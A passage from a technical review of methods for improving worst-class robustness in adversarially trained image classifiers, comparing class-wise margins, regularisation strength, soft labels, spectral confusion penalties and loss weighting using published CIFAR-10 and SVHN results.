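| Data and network | PGD training (%) | TRADES, β = 6 (%) | Remargin (%) |
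|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreAct-ResNet-18 | 43.6 / 17.3 | 50.7 / 22.4 | 48.1 / 24.5 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28 | 47.8 / 21.2 | 52.7 / 28.2 | 46.5 / 29.5 |
| SVHN, PreAct-ResNet-18 | 53.6 / 26.3 | 56.9 / 23.4 | 51.1 / 33.0 |
| SVHN, WRN-28 | 53.3 / 28.8 | 57.3 / 29.4 | 50.8 / 34.5 |

Remargin has the best worst-class figure in all four settings, six to eight points above PGD training. TRADES is the fairer comparison because Fair Robust Learning uses the same kind of loss. Compared with TRADES, Remargin improves the worst class by only one or two points on CIFAR-10, but by five to ten on SVHN. The average falls by 2.6 to 6.5 points.

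Xu and colleagues did not include a network trained with one larger margin for every class, so the table can't show how much of the gain comes from treating classes differently and how much comes from larger perturbations in general.

Their experiment on deer comes closer to isolating the effect. They trained a series of CIFAR-10 networks in which only the deer margin changed, from the usual size up to two and a half times as large (20/255, above the cap they use elsewhere). As the margin grew, the boundary error on deer fell, as did the total error on deer under attack, and the clean error on deer did not rise. In a parallel series, they kept the margin fixed and weighted the boundary error on deer up to 4.5 times as heavily. That also lowered the boundary error on deer, but it raised the clean error.

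This is the best evidence for enlarging the margin of a single class, but the published curves cover only deer. If the boundary simply moves, the network will mislabel some horses or birds as deer, and the curves for deer don't measure those errors.

Hardy (2022), in *[Re] An Implementation of Fair Robust Learning*, repeated the work with a much smaller model and dataset so that it would run in about ten hours on a free online graphics processor. Larger margins for the weak classes again narrowed the gaps between classes, but they lowered performance somewhat and did not make the weakest classes more robust. Gaps can narrow because the stronger classes get worse. Hardy had little chance to tune the settings, so the failure may be due more to the settings than to the method. *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* avoids the choice of margin by training against the worst mixture of classes.

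### Shrinking it

Wei and colleagues first trained eight networks on CIFAR-10 with PGD adversarial training, each using a single margin between 2/255 and 16/255 for all classes. They tested every network with a 10-step PGD attack at 8/255. To smooth out variation between epochs, they averaged each class's robust accuracy over epochs 101 to 120, when the networks were most robust, and again over epochs 181 to 200.

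In epochs 101 to 120, the easy classes became steadily more robust as the training margin grew, up to 16/255, but the hard classes became less robust once it exceeded 8/255, especially bird, cat and deer. By epochs 181 to 200, a larger margin helped every class. In line with this, networks trained above 8/255 ended with higher average robustness than the one trained at 8/255, but their peak near epoch 100 was hardly any higher.

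Wei and colleagues attribute the late gains to robust overfitting. On this view, a larger margin reduces the overfitting without improving the network's peak performance. They apply the same explanation to Fair Robust Learning and conclude that someone who saves the best checkpoint should give hard classes a smaller margin.

Their rule, which they call class-wise calibrated margin, sets the margin of class k after each epoch:

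$$\varepsilon_k \leftarrow (\lambda_1+t_k)\,\varepsilon$$

Here t_k is the class's robust training accuracy in the previous epoch, from 0 to 1, ε is the usual 8/255, and λ₁ is a constant that keeps the margin from becoming too small. With λ₁ = 0.5, a class gets a margin of 6.4/255 at t = 0.3, 8/255 at t = 0.5 and 9.6/255 at t = 0.7, and the margin always stays between 4/255 and 12/255. In training, bird, cat, deer and dog received less than 8/255, and the easy classes received more.

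The rule partly corrects itself. If a class's margin is too small, the network easily resists the weak attack, so t_k rises and the next margin is larger. The rule also creates a schedule that Wei and colleagues do not discuss, because robustness on the training pictures keeps rising during robust overfitting, which raises t_k and the margins. In the sweep, larger margins helped every class late in training, when this growth occurs.

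To test the margin rule alone, they applied it to PGD training and evaluated it with AutoAttack. Average robust accuracy rose from 46.7% to 47.6%, and worst-class robust accuracy from 20.1% to 22.8%. For these tests they chose the checkpoint with the highest sum of the two figures, not the highest average robust accuracy. The rule beat plain PGD training on both measures at every value of λ₁ they tried between 0.3 and 0.7. The gains were much smaller with TRADES, where the average rose from 48.3% to 48.4% and the worst class from 21.7% to 22.5%. The worst-class gain was not much larger than the standard deviation of 0.5 points between runs of plain TRADES.

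### Raising every margin and raising one

The sweep is weaker support for the rule than it looks, because each network used the same margin for all ten classes. Whenever cats faced a larger training attack, so did dogs, cars and every other class. The sweep therefore does not show what happens to cats when only they face a larger attack, as they could if each class had its own margin.

In the one-feature example, raising the training margin of both classes together makes the hard class less robust and the easy class more robust, as the previous section showed. This resembles what Wei and colleagues found in epochs 101 to 120, when large margins helped the easy classes and harmed the hard ones. But in the same one-feature example, the hard class does better when its margin is larger than its rival's, as the table above shows. So even if a network behaves exactly as in the sweep, cats could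 still benefit from a larger margin.

The direct evidence for smaller margins therefore comes from the test of the rule itself. That test changed several things at once. Hard classes got margins below 8/255, easy classes got margins above it, and all the margins could grow during training. Wei and colleagues did not test the reverse rule with everything else kept the same, though Lee and colleagues later tested something close to it.

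### The same change under TRADES and PGD training

DAFA, the method of Lee and colleagues, multiplies each class's margin by a factor near 1, which tends to be higher for a hard class than for the classes it resembles. The full method also changes the loss weights. Lee and colleagues tested the change of margins alone on CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 and the A³ attack, and reported the mean of the last five epochs in three training runs. The table shows their results beside those of Wei and colleagues, with the figure before the change of margins first.

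| Margin of hard classes | Training method | Average robust accuracy (%) | Worst-class robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller (Wei and colleagues) | PGD training | 46.7 → 47.6 | 20.1 → 22.8 |
| Smaller (Wei and colleagues) | TRADES | 48.3 → 48.4 | 21.7 → 22.5 |
| Larger (Lee and colleagues) | PGD training | 48.7 → 48.9 | 18.3 → 15.2 |
| Larger (Lee and colleagues) | TRADES | 49.8 → 49.5 | 21.3 → 23.6 |

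The two groups' results agree for PGD training. The worst class gains nearly three points when hard classes get smaller margins and loses three when they get larger ones. With TRADES, both changes help, but larger margins help more. Only changes within a row are comparable, because the attacks, checkpoints and training schedules differ.

Other tests by Lee and colleagues support both of their rows. With TRADES, larger margins raised worst-class robust accuracy from 21.5% to 23.7% on a PreAct-ResNet-18 and from 26.2% to 28.8% on a WRN-28. When they added the margins to DAFA's loss weights on the ResNet-18, the worst class gained a further 2.4 points with TRADES but lost 3.6 with PGD training. So the margins helped or hurt the worst class depending on the training method, both with and without the loss weights.

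They also reran the margin rule of Wei and colleagues with TRADES, together with its companion rule for the regularisation strength. Worst-class robust accuracy rose from 20.4% to 22.6%, but each figure had a standard deviation of 1.7 points. The rerun is therefore only weak evidence that smaller margins help hard classes in TRADES, and no evidence that they harm them.

### Are clean examples the difference?

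The loss of robustness with PGD training contradicts Lee and colleagues' theorem, so they looked for which of its conditions failed. They first returned to two classes, birds and cats, and trained three classifiers with TRADES, giving the classes equal margins or one class a larger margin. They tested all three at 6/255. The two classes did about equally well when their margins were equal, and otherwise the class with the larger margin had higher accuracy, both on clean pictures and under attack. Repeating the experiment with PGD training gave the same result.

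PGD training therefore agrees with the theorem when there are two classes, but not when there are ten. Lee and colleagues suggest that this is because PGD trains only on attacked pictures. With two classes, an attack can push a cat only towards birds, and a boundary that includes the attacked cats will normally include the clean ones too. With ten classes, attacks push cats towards dogs, deer, frogs and others. The network may learn to label those outlying pictures as cats and still assign the region between them, where the clean cats are, to some third class. TRADES has a loss term for clean pictures, which should keep that region labelled as cat.

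The clean accuracy results fit this account. When hard classes got larger margins in PGD training, the worst class's clean accuracy dropped from 64.6% to 54.9%, while average clean accuracy fell by only 1.5 points. In the TRADES test on the PreAct-ResNet-18, the worst class's clean accuracy stayed at about 66 to 67%. The deer class in Xu and colleagues' experiment also kept its clean accuracy, and Fair Robust Learning, like TRADES, trains on clean images.

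Lee and colleagues then tested the idea by adding clean examples to PGD training. They used AVmixup, which replaces each attacked picture with a random point on the line between it and the clean original, and keeps the original label. The network therefore trains on examples ranging from the centre of a class to its attacked edge. With AVmixup, larger margins for hard classes raised worst-class robust accuracy by about two points, to 16.4%, whereas in plain PGD training they had lowered it by three points.

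The change of sign supports the explanation, but the test has two weaknesses. First, the final 16.4% is below the 18.3% that plain PGD training reached without any change of margins, so the method does not improve the worst class's robustness over plain PGD training. Second, AVmixup weakens the training attack, because most points on the line are closer to the clean picture than the end is. In the sweep by Wei and colleagues, larger margins harmed hard classes only above 8/255. The hard classes in the AVmixup test may have benefited because their typical perturbation was well below that level, whether or not the network saw clean pictures.

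TRADES also differs from PGD training in that its penalty compares the prediction for an attacked picture with the prediction for the clean picture, not with the correct label. Large perturbations may harm hard classes less under TRADES because this target is easier to match. AVmixup keeps the correct label throughout, so its result suggests that larger margins can help without the easier target, though that target may still contribute to the gain in TRADES.

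### Or is it robust overfitting?

Wei and colleagues base their explanation on when the measurement is made, not on the kind of loss. They expect larger margins for hard classes to look good at the end of a long training run and bad at its peak. If timing were the whole explanation, the gain Lee and colleagues found with TRADES should come from overfitted networks.

Their training schedule makes this unlikely. Lee and colleagues trained for 110 epochs, cut the learning rate at epochs 100 and 105, and averaged the results from epoch 106 onwards. Robust overfitting normally starts after the first cut, so it had at most ten epochs to develop, compared with a hundred in the late measurements of the sweep. Even so, a larger margin improved the worst class by 2.3 points.

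Wei and colleagues' own comparison of Fair Robust Learning with TRADES also fits their explanation only partly. At the last checkpoint, worst-class robust accuracy was 23.1% with Fair Robust Learning and 18.5% with TRADES, a lead of 4.6 points. At the best checkpoint, the figures were 25.4% and 21.7%, a lead of 3.7 points. The lead is somewhat larger at the last checkpoint, as the overfitting account predicts, but most of it is already present at the best checkpoint. Wei and colleagues call Fair Robust Learning's progress marginal because they compare it with TRADES plus weight averaging, which reached 24.2%.

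These figures can't fully rule out harm from the larger margins, because Fair Robust Learning also changes the loss weights, which may explain its lead at the peak. The method also starts from an already trained network, so its best checkpoint comes at a different stage from that of a network trained from scratch.

Robust overfitting may still explain the late part of the sweep, where larger margins helped every class. It accounts less well for the difference between training methods. Lee and colleagues found that larger margins helped the worst class with TRADES but harmed it with PGD training, and timing alone does not explain this reversal.

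None of these experiments changes the margin of only one hard class under both training methods and measures all ten classes at both the peak and the end. The deer experiment changes one class's margin but reports results only for that class. The sweep measures every class at both times but raises all the margins together and uses only PGD training. DAFA's test covers both training methods but changes several margins at once and reports only one stage of training.

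For PGD training, the available results all favour smaller margins for hard classes when the goal is the best checkpoint. For TRADES, larger margins have generally worked better, especially when the margins of similar classes are reduced at the same time. Changing the margins alone mostly gains one to three points, and the worst-class result often varies by a point or more between runs, so a single training run could easily be misleading.

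### Margins for each example

If classes need different margins, pictures within a class may too, such as a blurred cat and a clear one. Several methods set the strength of the attack for each picture. Wei and colleagues tested one of them, Friendly Adversarial Training, which stops the attack on a picture soon after the network starts to misclassify it. The network therefore trains with small perturbations on pictures it can barely recognise and with the full attack on those it recognises easily.

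Friendly Adversarial Training reduces the perturbation for difficult pictures, much as the class-wise rule does for difficult classes, but it did not improve robust accuracy on the worst class. At the best checkpoint, its worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack was 17.2%, compared with 20.1% for PGD training and 21.7% for TRADES. Its average robust accuracy was 45.7%, only a point below that of PGD training. On clean pictures the order was reversed, with a worst-class accuracy of 69.2% for Friendly Adversarial Training and 63.9% for PGD training.

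Those figures suggest that the attacks on hard classes were too weak. Many cat images are already close to being misclassified, so the attack on them stops early and the network rarely trains on cats perturbed by close to 8/255. This helps clean accuracy, but the test attack uses the full margin. The class-wise rule limits this problem because all cats share a margin that depends on their average accuracy and can't fall below a set minimum. When Wei and colleagues combined their rule with Friendly Adversarial Training, they raised λ₁ from 0.5 to 0.7 to keep the attack on hard classes from becoming too weak.

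They give two other reasons for preferring classes to single examples. Existing per-example methods aim at average robustness and have no term for the weakest class. A setting based on thousands of pictures also fluctuates less than one based on a single picture. Both reasons are plausible, but their experiments don't rule out the simpler possibility that the attacks were too weak. Results from one method are also limited evidence about per-example margins in general.

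The result recurred on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small pictures in 200 classes, where Wei and colleagues used a margin of 4/255 and averaged robust accuracy over the least robust fifth of the classes. Friendly Adversarial Training reached 2.6%, PGD training 3.6% and TRADES 3.7%. On CIFAR-10, adding class-wise margins to Friendly Adversarial Training raised its worst-class robust accuracy to 18.9%, still below the 20.1% that PGD training reached with the same margin for every picture.

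## How strongly should each class be regularised?

Besides the margin, the main setting in TRADES is the regularisation strength β, which is normally the same for all pictures, commonly 6. If a larger β reduces clean accuracy more for hard classes than for easy ones, each class may need its own value. Researchers have also varied how sharply the training labels favour the correct class, and have penalised the network's most common confusions between classes.

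### What β trades within a class

The split between clean error and boundary error, which Xu and colleagues use to set margins, also shows what β does to a single class. For class k,

$$\Pr(\text{wrong under attack})=\Pr\big(f(x)\neq k\big)+\Pr\big(f(x)=k\ \text{and}\ f(x+\delta)\neq k\ \text{for some}\ \delta\big)$$

where f(x) is the label the network chooses and δ stays within the margin. The first term is the clean error and the second the boundary error. (The printed formula omits the condition f(x) = k, so it counts some pictures twice: those that the network already gets wrong and an attack could push back to the right side.)

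In TRADES, the clean loss targets clean error, and the penalty, weighted by β, targets boundary error. A network that gave every picture the same probabilities would have zero penalty, so a large β favours flatter predictions. As a result, some pictures near a boundary end up on the wrong side of it. A class becomes more robust only if its boundary error falls by more than its clean error rises.

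Xu and colleagues trained a PreAct-ResNet-18 with β = 1 and β = 6 and tested it with PGD at 8/255. Each cell shows the average error followed by the highest error of any class. That class may differ between columns.

| Data | β | Clean error (%) | Boundary error (%) | Error under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 14.6 / 31.2 | 43.1 / 64.6 | 57.7 / 84.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 19.6 / 39.1 | 29.9 / 49.5 | 49.3 / 77.6 |
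| SVHN | 1 | 9.9 / 18.6 | 39.1 / 60.6 | 48.0 / 78.3 |
| SVHN | 6 | 10.5 / 23.4 | 32.5 / 52.5 | 43.1 / 76.6 |

On SVHN, the larger β lowers average error under attack by 4.9 points and raises average clean error by only 0.6. The trade-off is much less favourable for the worst class, whose error under attack falls by 1.7 points while its clean error rises by 4.8. The difference is smaller on CIFAR-10, where error under attack falls by 7.1 points for the worst class and 8.4 on average, and clean error rises by 7.9 points for the worst class and 5.0 on average.

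### Raising β for every class, and for deer alone

Wei and colleagues ran a finer sweep on CIFAR-10, training TRADES networks with β from 1 to 8. They averaged each class's accuracy over epochs 151 to 170, when TRADES is most robust. As β grew, the easy classes became more robust and lost little clean accuracy. The hard classes, especially bird, cat and deer, gained only a little robustness and lost much more clean accuracy.

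They link this to their Theorem 4, which describes the same pattern for the strength of the training attack rather than for β. As in their margin sweep, they used a single setting for all ten classes, so the results don't show what happens when cats have a β of 4 and cars a β of 8.

The deer experiment of Xu and colleagues comes closer to that question. Their boundary loss is the TRADES penalty, so when they gave it more weight for deer, they were in effect raising β for that class alone. This lowered the boundary error on deer at the cost of clean error, from which they conclude that the weight only exchanges one kind of error for the other within the class. (Elsewhere in the paper they write that even a large weight does not sufficiently reduce the boundary error, which fits their description of the experiment less well.)

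A larger β therefore helps little for deer. A smaller β might recover clean accuracy without much loss of robustness, but the experiment included no values below the common one.

### A regularisation strength for each class

Wei and colleagues set β with almost the same rule as their calibrated margins:

$$\beta_k \leftarrow (\lambda_2+t_k)\,\beta$$

Here t_k is again the class's robust accuracy on the training images in the previous epoch, and λ₂ is a constant, normally 0.5. With a base value of β = 6, a class at t = 0.3 gets a β of 4.8, and a class at t = 0.7 gets 7.2. The paper's algorithm box has ε where this equation has β. This must be a misprint, because using ε would make every β_k about 0.03 and almost remove the penalty.

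The loss for a picture of class k becomes

$$\frac{L(\theta,x,k)+\beta_k\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x')\big)}{1+\beta_k}$$

Here f_θ(x) is the list of probabilities, as in the TRADES formula. Without the divisor, the weights on the two terms would add up to 5.8 for the class at t = 0.3 and 8.2 for the class at t = 0.7. The easier class would then count about 41% more in training, the opposite of the intention. With the divisor, the weights add up to 1 for every class, and β_k only sets the split between the two terms. The clean loss gets about 17% of the weight in the harder class and 12% in the easier one.

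In the one-feature example from earlier sections, the divisor reverses the effect on the hard class. Suppose the classifier's loss for each class is the clean error plus β_k times the boundary error under an attack of 0.5. With β = 1 for both classes, this loss equals the error under attack, and the best threshold is −0.08, as before. If β is multiplied by 0.8 for the hard class and by 1.2 for the easy one, the same factors as above, then without the divisor the threshold moves to 0.00, nearer the hard class, and that class's error under attack rises from 21.5% to 22.7%. With the divisor, the threshold moves to −0.11 and the error falls to 21.0%.

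Because of the divisor, the rule mostly gives the clean pictures of hard classes a heavier loss weight. The weight on the clean loss differs by 41% between the classes at t = 0.7 and t = 0.3, while the weight on the penalty differs by only 6%.

Wei and colleagues tested the rule alone on CIFAR-10 with a PreAct-ResNet-18 and AutoAttack. Worst-class robust accuracy rose from 21.7% with plain TRADES to 23.5%, and average robust accuracy rose from 48.3% to 48.9%. Adding the calibrated margins brought the worst class to 23.8% and the average to 49.2%. The rule's own 1.8-point gain for the worst class is modest, but it is over three times the standard deviation between runs of plain TRADES and more than twice the gain from the margins alone. Lee and colleagues reran both rules, but their results were too noisy to confirm the gain.

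It is hard to credit the gain to class differences in β, partly because the size of the loss also changes. The divisor in the printed formula makes the whole loss about a seventh as large as in plain TRADES, while the learning rate and weight decay stay the same. A run with the divisor and β = 6 for every class would show whether this matters, but the ablation doesn't include one.

In a run with λ₂ = 0.4 that also used the calibrated margins, β was about 6, the ordinary setting, for the hard classes and higher for the easy ones. A β of 6 means that t_k was about 0.6, so with λ₂ = 0.5 the hard classes would have had a β of about 6.6. The rule therefore strengthened the penalty on easy classes compared with plain TRADES, rather than weakening it on hard ones as the argument from the sweep would suggest. Lee and colleagues likewise describe earlier fairness methods as regularising easy classes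 more strongly than hard ones.

The rule is not very sensitive to λ₂. With the margins included, worst-class robust accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack was clearly higher than with plain TRADES for every value from 0.3 to 0.7. The average was slightly higher only for values from 0.4 to 0.6.

### Labels softened by class

β regularises a network by making its predictions stable. Another common way is to make them less confident, by training on soft labels. An ordinary label gives the correct class a probability of 1 and the others 0. Label smoothing with coefficient γ gives the correct class 1 − γ and divides γ equally among the rest.

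In *Improving Adversarial Robust Fairness via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, Zhao, Duan and colleagues (2023) tested whether regularisation strength should differ between classes. They ran PGD training on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, first with γ = 0.2 for every class, then with 0.05 for the hard classes and 0.35 for the easy ones. The second setting raised robust accuracy under a PGD attack from 24.2% to 30.2% for cats and from 30.9% to 39.1% for deer. The average rose only from 52.1% to 52.4%. Results were similar for MobileNet-v2, a small network designed for phones.

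The gradient may explain why this works. For each class, the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's raw score is the predicted probability minus the label's probability. A network that starts by giving all ten classes 10% is 85 points short of a label of 0.95, but only 55 points short of a label of 0.65. Hard classes therefore produce larger gradients from the start. Later, the loss stops pushing up the network's confidence in an easy class once it reaches 65%, while pictures of hard classes continue to produce gradients that raise it.

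Zhao and colleagues also prove that, with two classes, using sharper labels for the hard class and softer labels for the easy one narrows the gap between their losses. But they model training as a single gradient step from a network that gives each class a probability of 50%, and they assume that the hard class still has the higher loss after that step. The proof is therefore a reason to expect the effect, but the evidence for it comes from the experiments.

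Their full method takes its soft labels from a second network. In distillation, a small "student" network learns to match the probabilities that a larger, already trained "teacher" gives. A number called the temperature, τ, controls how soft those probabilities are:

$$p_i=\frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

where z_i is the teacher's raw score for class i. With three classes and scores of 3, 1 and 0, the first class gets 84% at τ = 1, 98% at τ = 0.5 and only 45% at τ = 5. Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation gives each class its own temperature and updates it after every epoch:

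$$\tau_k \leftarrow \tau_k-\eta\,\frac{R_k-\bar R}{\max_j |R_j-\bar R|}$$

R_k is the student's cross-entropy loss on attacked training images of class k, R̄ is the average over classes, and η starts at 0.1. A class with an above-average loss gets a lower temperature, which makes its labels sharper. The fraction lies between −1 and 1, so no temperature changes by more than η in one update. All temperatures start at 1 and stay between 0.5 and 5 on CIFAR-10.

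The student learns from clean and attacked pictures together, and the target for both is the teacher's prediction on the clean picture. The method sets two temperatures for each class, one for clean pictures and one for attacked ones, because a class can be hard on one kind of picture and not on the other.

An extended version, *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), separates the effect of the class settings from that of the teacher. The table gives AutoAttack results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The teacher is a WRN-34-10 trained with TRADES.

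| Labels | Average robust accuracy (%) | Worst-class robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher, same smoothing for every class | 47.2 | 18.0 |
| No teacher, smoothing adapted to each class | 46.1 | 25.7 |
| Teacher, same temperature for every class | 51.3 | 25.5 |
| Teacher, fixed at 0.5 for hard classes and 5 for easy ones | 45.3 | 24.4 |
| Teacher, temperature adapted to each class | 50.3 | 31.0 |

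Adapting the labels to each class improves the worst class by 7.7 points without a teacher and 5.5 with one, and lowers the average by about a point in both cases. The teacher alone helps a great deal, so comparisons with methods that lack one, such as plain TRADES at 25.9%, are weak evidence about the effect of the class settings.

The fixed temperatures differ between classes in the direction that the theory recommends, but they do worse on both measures than a single temperature for every class. At τ = 5, the labels of easy classes are probably too flat for the student to learn enough from them.

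On a MobileNet-v2, adaptive temperatures raised worst-class robust accuracy from 23.9% to 30.3% but lowered the average from 50.7% to 48.7%. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, robust accuracy on the worst tenth of the classes rose from 3.7% to 5.6%, and the average fell by a percentage point.

Soft labels can also be combined with other class-specific settings. On the ResNet-18, adding class-specific loss weights raised accuracy on the worst class from 31.0% to 31.8%. Also enlarging the margins of hard classes raised it to 35.0%, with an average accuracy of 49.2%. The student also trains on clean images, so the gain from larger margins is consistent with the finding that larger margins for hard classes help under TRADES.

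The smoothing rule and the β rule both make the correct label count for more in hard classes and regularise easy classes more heavily.

### A penalty on the network's confusions

Fairly Adversarial Training penalises the variance between classes' losses, which doesn't depend on which wrong classes the model predicts. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization*, by Jin and colleagues, instead penalises the spectral norm of the robust confusion matrix, the quantity in the bound described earlier. Each column of this matrix gives the fractions of one class's attacked pictures that the model mistakes for each of the other classes. The column's sum is that class's robust error, so the worst-class robust error is the largest column sum.

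The spectral norm stands in for that largest sum, which for ten classes can be at most √10 ≈ 3.2 times the norm. Jin and colleagues generated a million random matrices and found that the ratio averaged 1.06 and never exceeded 1.16, which they take as a sign that the bound is tight. But random matrices tend to have columns of similar size, unlike the matrix for a network with one very weak class. If only one class had errors, spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, the ratio would be exactly 3. The norm is therefore a looser guide in some of the cases where fairness is worst.

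Training against the norm runs into a difficulty, because the entries are counts of mistakes. A small change to the parameters usually leaves a count unchanged, so it has no useful gradient. The method gets around this in steps:

1. It computes how strongly the norm depends on each entry, which is cheap.
2. It replaces each count with a smooth loss, averaged over the pictures behind that entry, which measures how far the predictions are from the correct label.
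3. It assumes that lowering this loss also lowers the count.
4. It multiplies the dependence from step 1 by the gradient of the smooth loss, adds up the results over all pairs of classes, and adds α times the total to the gradient of the ordinary adversarial loss.

Suppose a network that classifies cats, dogs and cars mistakes 50% of attacked cat images for dogs and 30% of attacked dog images for cats, and makes every other confusion 5% of the time. The norm's derivative is 0.99 with respect to the entry for cats mistaken for dogs, 0.10 for cats mistaken for cars, and less than 0.001 for dogs mistaken for cats. The penalty therefore acts almost entirely on the largest confusion, and has almost no effect on the second largest until the largest has shrunk.

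The method therefore uses a single strength, α = 0.3, for all classes, and the matrix determines how much pressure each pair of classes receives. A second setting, γ, which is unrelated to label smoothing, controls what the matrix includes. At γ = 0 it contains only actual mistakes, and at γ = 0.1 it also includes pictures that the network classifies correctly by a narrow margin.

Jin and colleagues used AutoAttack to test the penalty on CIFAR-10, both when fine-tuning a trained TRADES network for two epochs and when training from scratch. In the table, Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning is the method that trains against the worst mixture of classes.

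| Network | Method | Average robust accuracy (%) | Worst-class robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10, fine-tuned | TRADES, before fine-tuning | 52.5 | 23.2 |
| | Fair Robust Learning, 80 epochs | 50.0 | 35.4 |
| | Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning, 2 epochs | 52.5 | 35.4 |
| | Spectral penalty, γ = 0, 2 epochs | 53.5 | 36.3 |
| PreAct-ResNet-18, from scratch | TRADES | 49.1 | 20.7 |
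| | Full method of Wei and colleagues, with TRADES | 50.1 | 26.5 |
| | Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning, with TRADES | 48.5 | 33.6 |
| | Spectral penalty, γ = 0.1 | 49.7 | 34.9 |

The penalty raises the worst class by 13 to 14 points over TRADES without lowering the average, a far larger gain than from class-specific β. In training from scratch, the worst class's clean accuracy also rose, from 66.1% to 69.7%. But the penalty leads Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning by only about a point, and a single method's worst-class result can vary that much between runs. The gain is smaller on stronger networks. On a WRN-28-10 trained with a million extra generated images, the penalty with γ = 0.1 raised the worst class from 33.8% to 37.8% and lowered the average by half a point.

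*Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2025) later applied a related penalty to randomised smoothing, and *Confusion-Aware Spectral Regularizer for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) applied one to data in which some classes are rare.

Jin and colleagues also found that, in an adversarially trained WRN-28-10, the class with the lowest robust accuracy on the training set was not the one with the lowest on the test set. A rule that judges classes by their training images, as the rules for β and temperature do, could therefore favour the wrong class. They found that the weak classes in the two sets matched even less closely after fine-tuning with Fair Robust Learning or Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning, while their own penalty kept the match closer.

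Their penalty has the same problem, because its confusion matrix also comes from the training set. But a misleading training set cannot be the whole explanation, because Fair Robust Learning, as Xu and colleagues designed it, measures class errors on images held out from training.

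## How should the training loss be weighted across classes?

A more direct way to favour a weak class is to make its mistakes count for more. If L_k(θ) is the average loss on attacked pictures of class k, training minimises

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,L_k(\theta),\qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k=1$$

When the K classes are equally large, ordinary adversarial training sets every loss weight w_k to 1/K, which is 0.10 on CIFAR-10. Increasing a class's loss weight scales the gradient from every picture of that class by the same factor. Unlike a larger margin, it does not change the pictures the network learns from, and unlike a larger β, it does not change the balance between clean accuracy and stable predictions.

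The next table uses the one-feature example again, in which the hard class is twice as spread out as the easy one. Both training margins stay at 0.5, and only the loss weights change.

| Weight of hard class | Weight of easy class | Boundary | Error under attack of 0.5, hard (%) | Error under attack of 0.5, easy (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.27 | 27.0 | 3.8 | 15.4 |
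| 1/2 | 1/2 | −0.08 | 21.5 | 7.8 | 14.6 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | −0.50 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| 3/4 | 1/4 | −0.79 | 12.6 | 23.9 | 18.3 |

Doubling the hard class's weight relative to the easy class's makes the two equally vulnerable. It puts the boundary in the same place as margins of 0.92 and 0.08 did. Weights and margins have the same effect in this example because only the threshold can move, but their effects may differ in a real network.

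The average error is lowest when the classes are weighted equally, and it changes slowly around that point. Raising the hard class's weight from 1/3 to 2/3 therefore reduces its error by 11 points and adds only half a point to the average. Beyond 2/3, the easy class has the highest error, and both the worst-class error and the average rise.

### Fixed weights

In *WAT*, Li and Liu (2023) found a similar pattern in a real network. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, gave the cat class (class 4, counting from one) a fixed weight between 0.05 and 0.25, and divided the rest equally among the other nine classes. As the weight rose from 0.05 to 0.15, worst-class robust accuracy grew by 23.1% while the average dropped by 0.09%. Both fell as the weight rose from 0.15 to 0.25.

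Li and Liu don't state whether 23.1% is a relative gain or a rise in percentage points. A relative gain would be about five points if the worst class started in the low twenties. Their other percentages are mostly points, but a 23-point rise would require a start far below the 25.2% that plain TRADES reached in their tests under a 100-step PGD attack. Such a low start is possible because a weight of 0.05 is half of an equal share. Part of the rise therefore just reverses the effect of that low weight, and only the gain from raising the weight above 0.10 is an improvement on ordinary training.

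At a weight of 0.25, the cat class counts three times as much as any other class. Another hard class, such as deer, has probably become the weakest at that weight, as the easy class does in the last row of the table.

Benz and colleagues tried much larger fixed weights on cats, apparently in a network with normal training. A weight ten times that of the other classes raised accuracy on cats only from 83.7% to 84.1%, and lowered average accuracy from 92.9% to 90.8%. With a weight of 100, accuracy on cats reached 97.0% and the average fell to 60.9%. One likely reason the weight of ten helped cats so little is that a normally trained network ends up fitting nearly all its training pictures, so the loss on cats is close to zero and multiplying it by ten changes little. Adversarial training leaves a substantial loss on the training pictures, so much smaller weights have an effect.

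Fixed weights could also be based on the results of a first training run. Pethick, Chrysos and Cevher (2023), in *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class*, measured the robust accuracy of each class in a PGD-trained network, then trained a second network, sampling the weaker classes more often. Robust accuracy on the worst class did not improve. It was 21.8% and 23.3% in two versions of the second network, compared with 23.5% in the first network.

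This was a weak test. The sampling rule mixed a softmax of the negative accuracies with equal shares. If the accuracies were entered as fractions, as the paper prints them, the weakest class made up between 11% and 12% of the training images in the stronger version, up from 10%.

### Weights that follow the errors

Benz and colleagues also tested weights that change during training. Every class starts with a weight of 1. After each epoch, a class gains 0.05 if its accuracy is at or below the average and loses 0.05 if it is above. A class just below average therefore gains as much as cat does. The printed rule sets no minimum weight, so a class that stayed above average for 20 epochs would reach zero. A class is likely to fall below average before then, because the network learns less from it as its weight shrinks.

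With adversarial training of a ResNet-56, the rule raised robust accuracy on cats by about 7 points but lowered average robust accuracy from 48.8% to 40.2%. The gap between the average and the worst class shrank from over 30 points to around 15, and more than half of that reduction came from the drop in the average. When Li and Liu reran the method on a ResNet-18, worst-class robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 29.2%, compared with 21.7% for TRADES. The average was again about eight points lower (40.3% compared with 48.6%).

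Xu and colleagues derive their weights from the fairness constraints in Fair Robust Learning, which let a class's clean error A_i and boundary error B_i exceed the average by at most τ₁ and τ₂. The standard way to handle such constraints is to add each one to the objective with a factor called a Lagrange multiplier:

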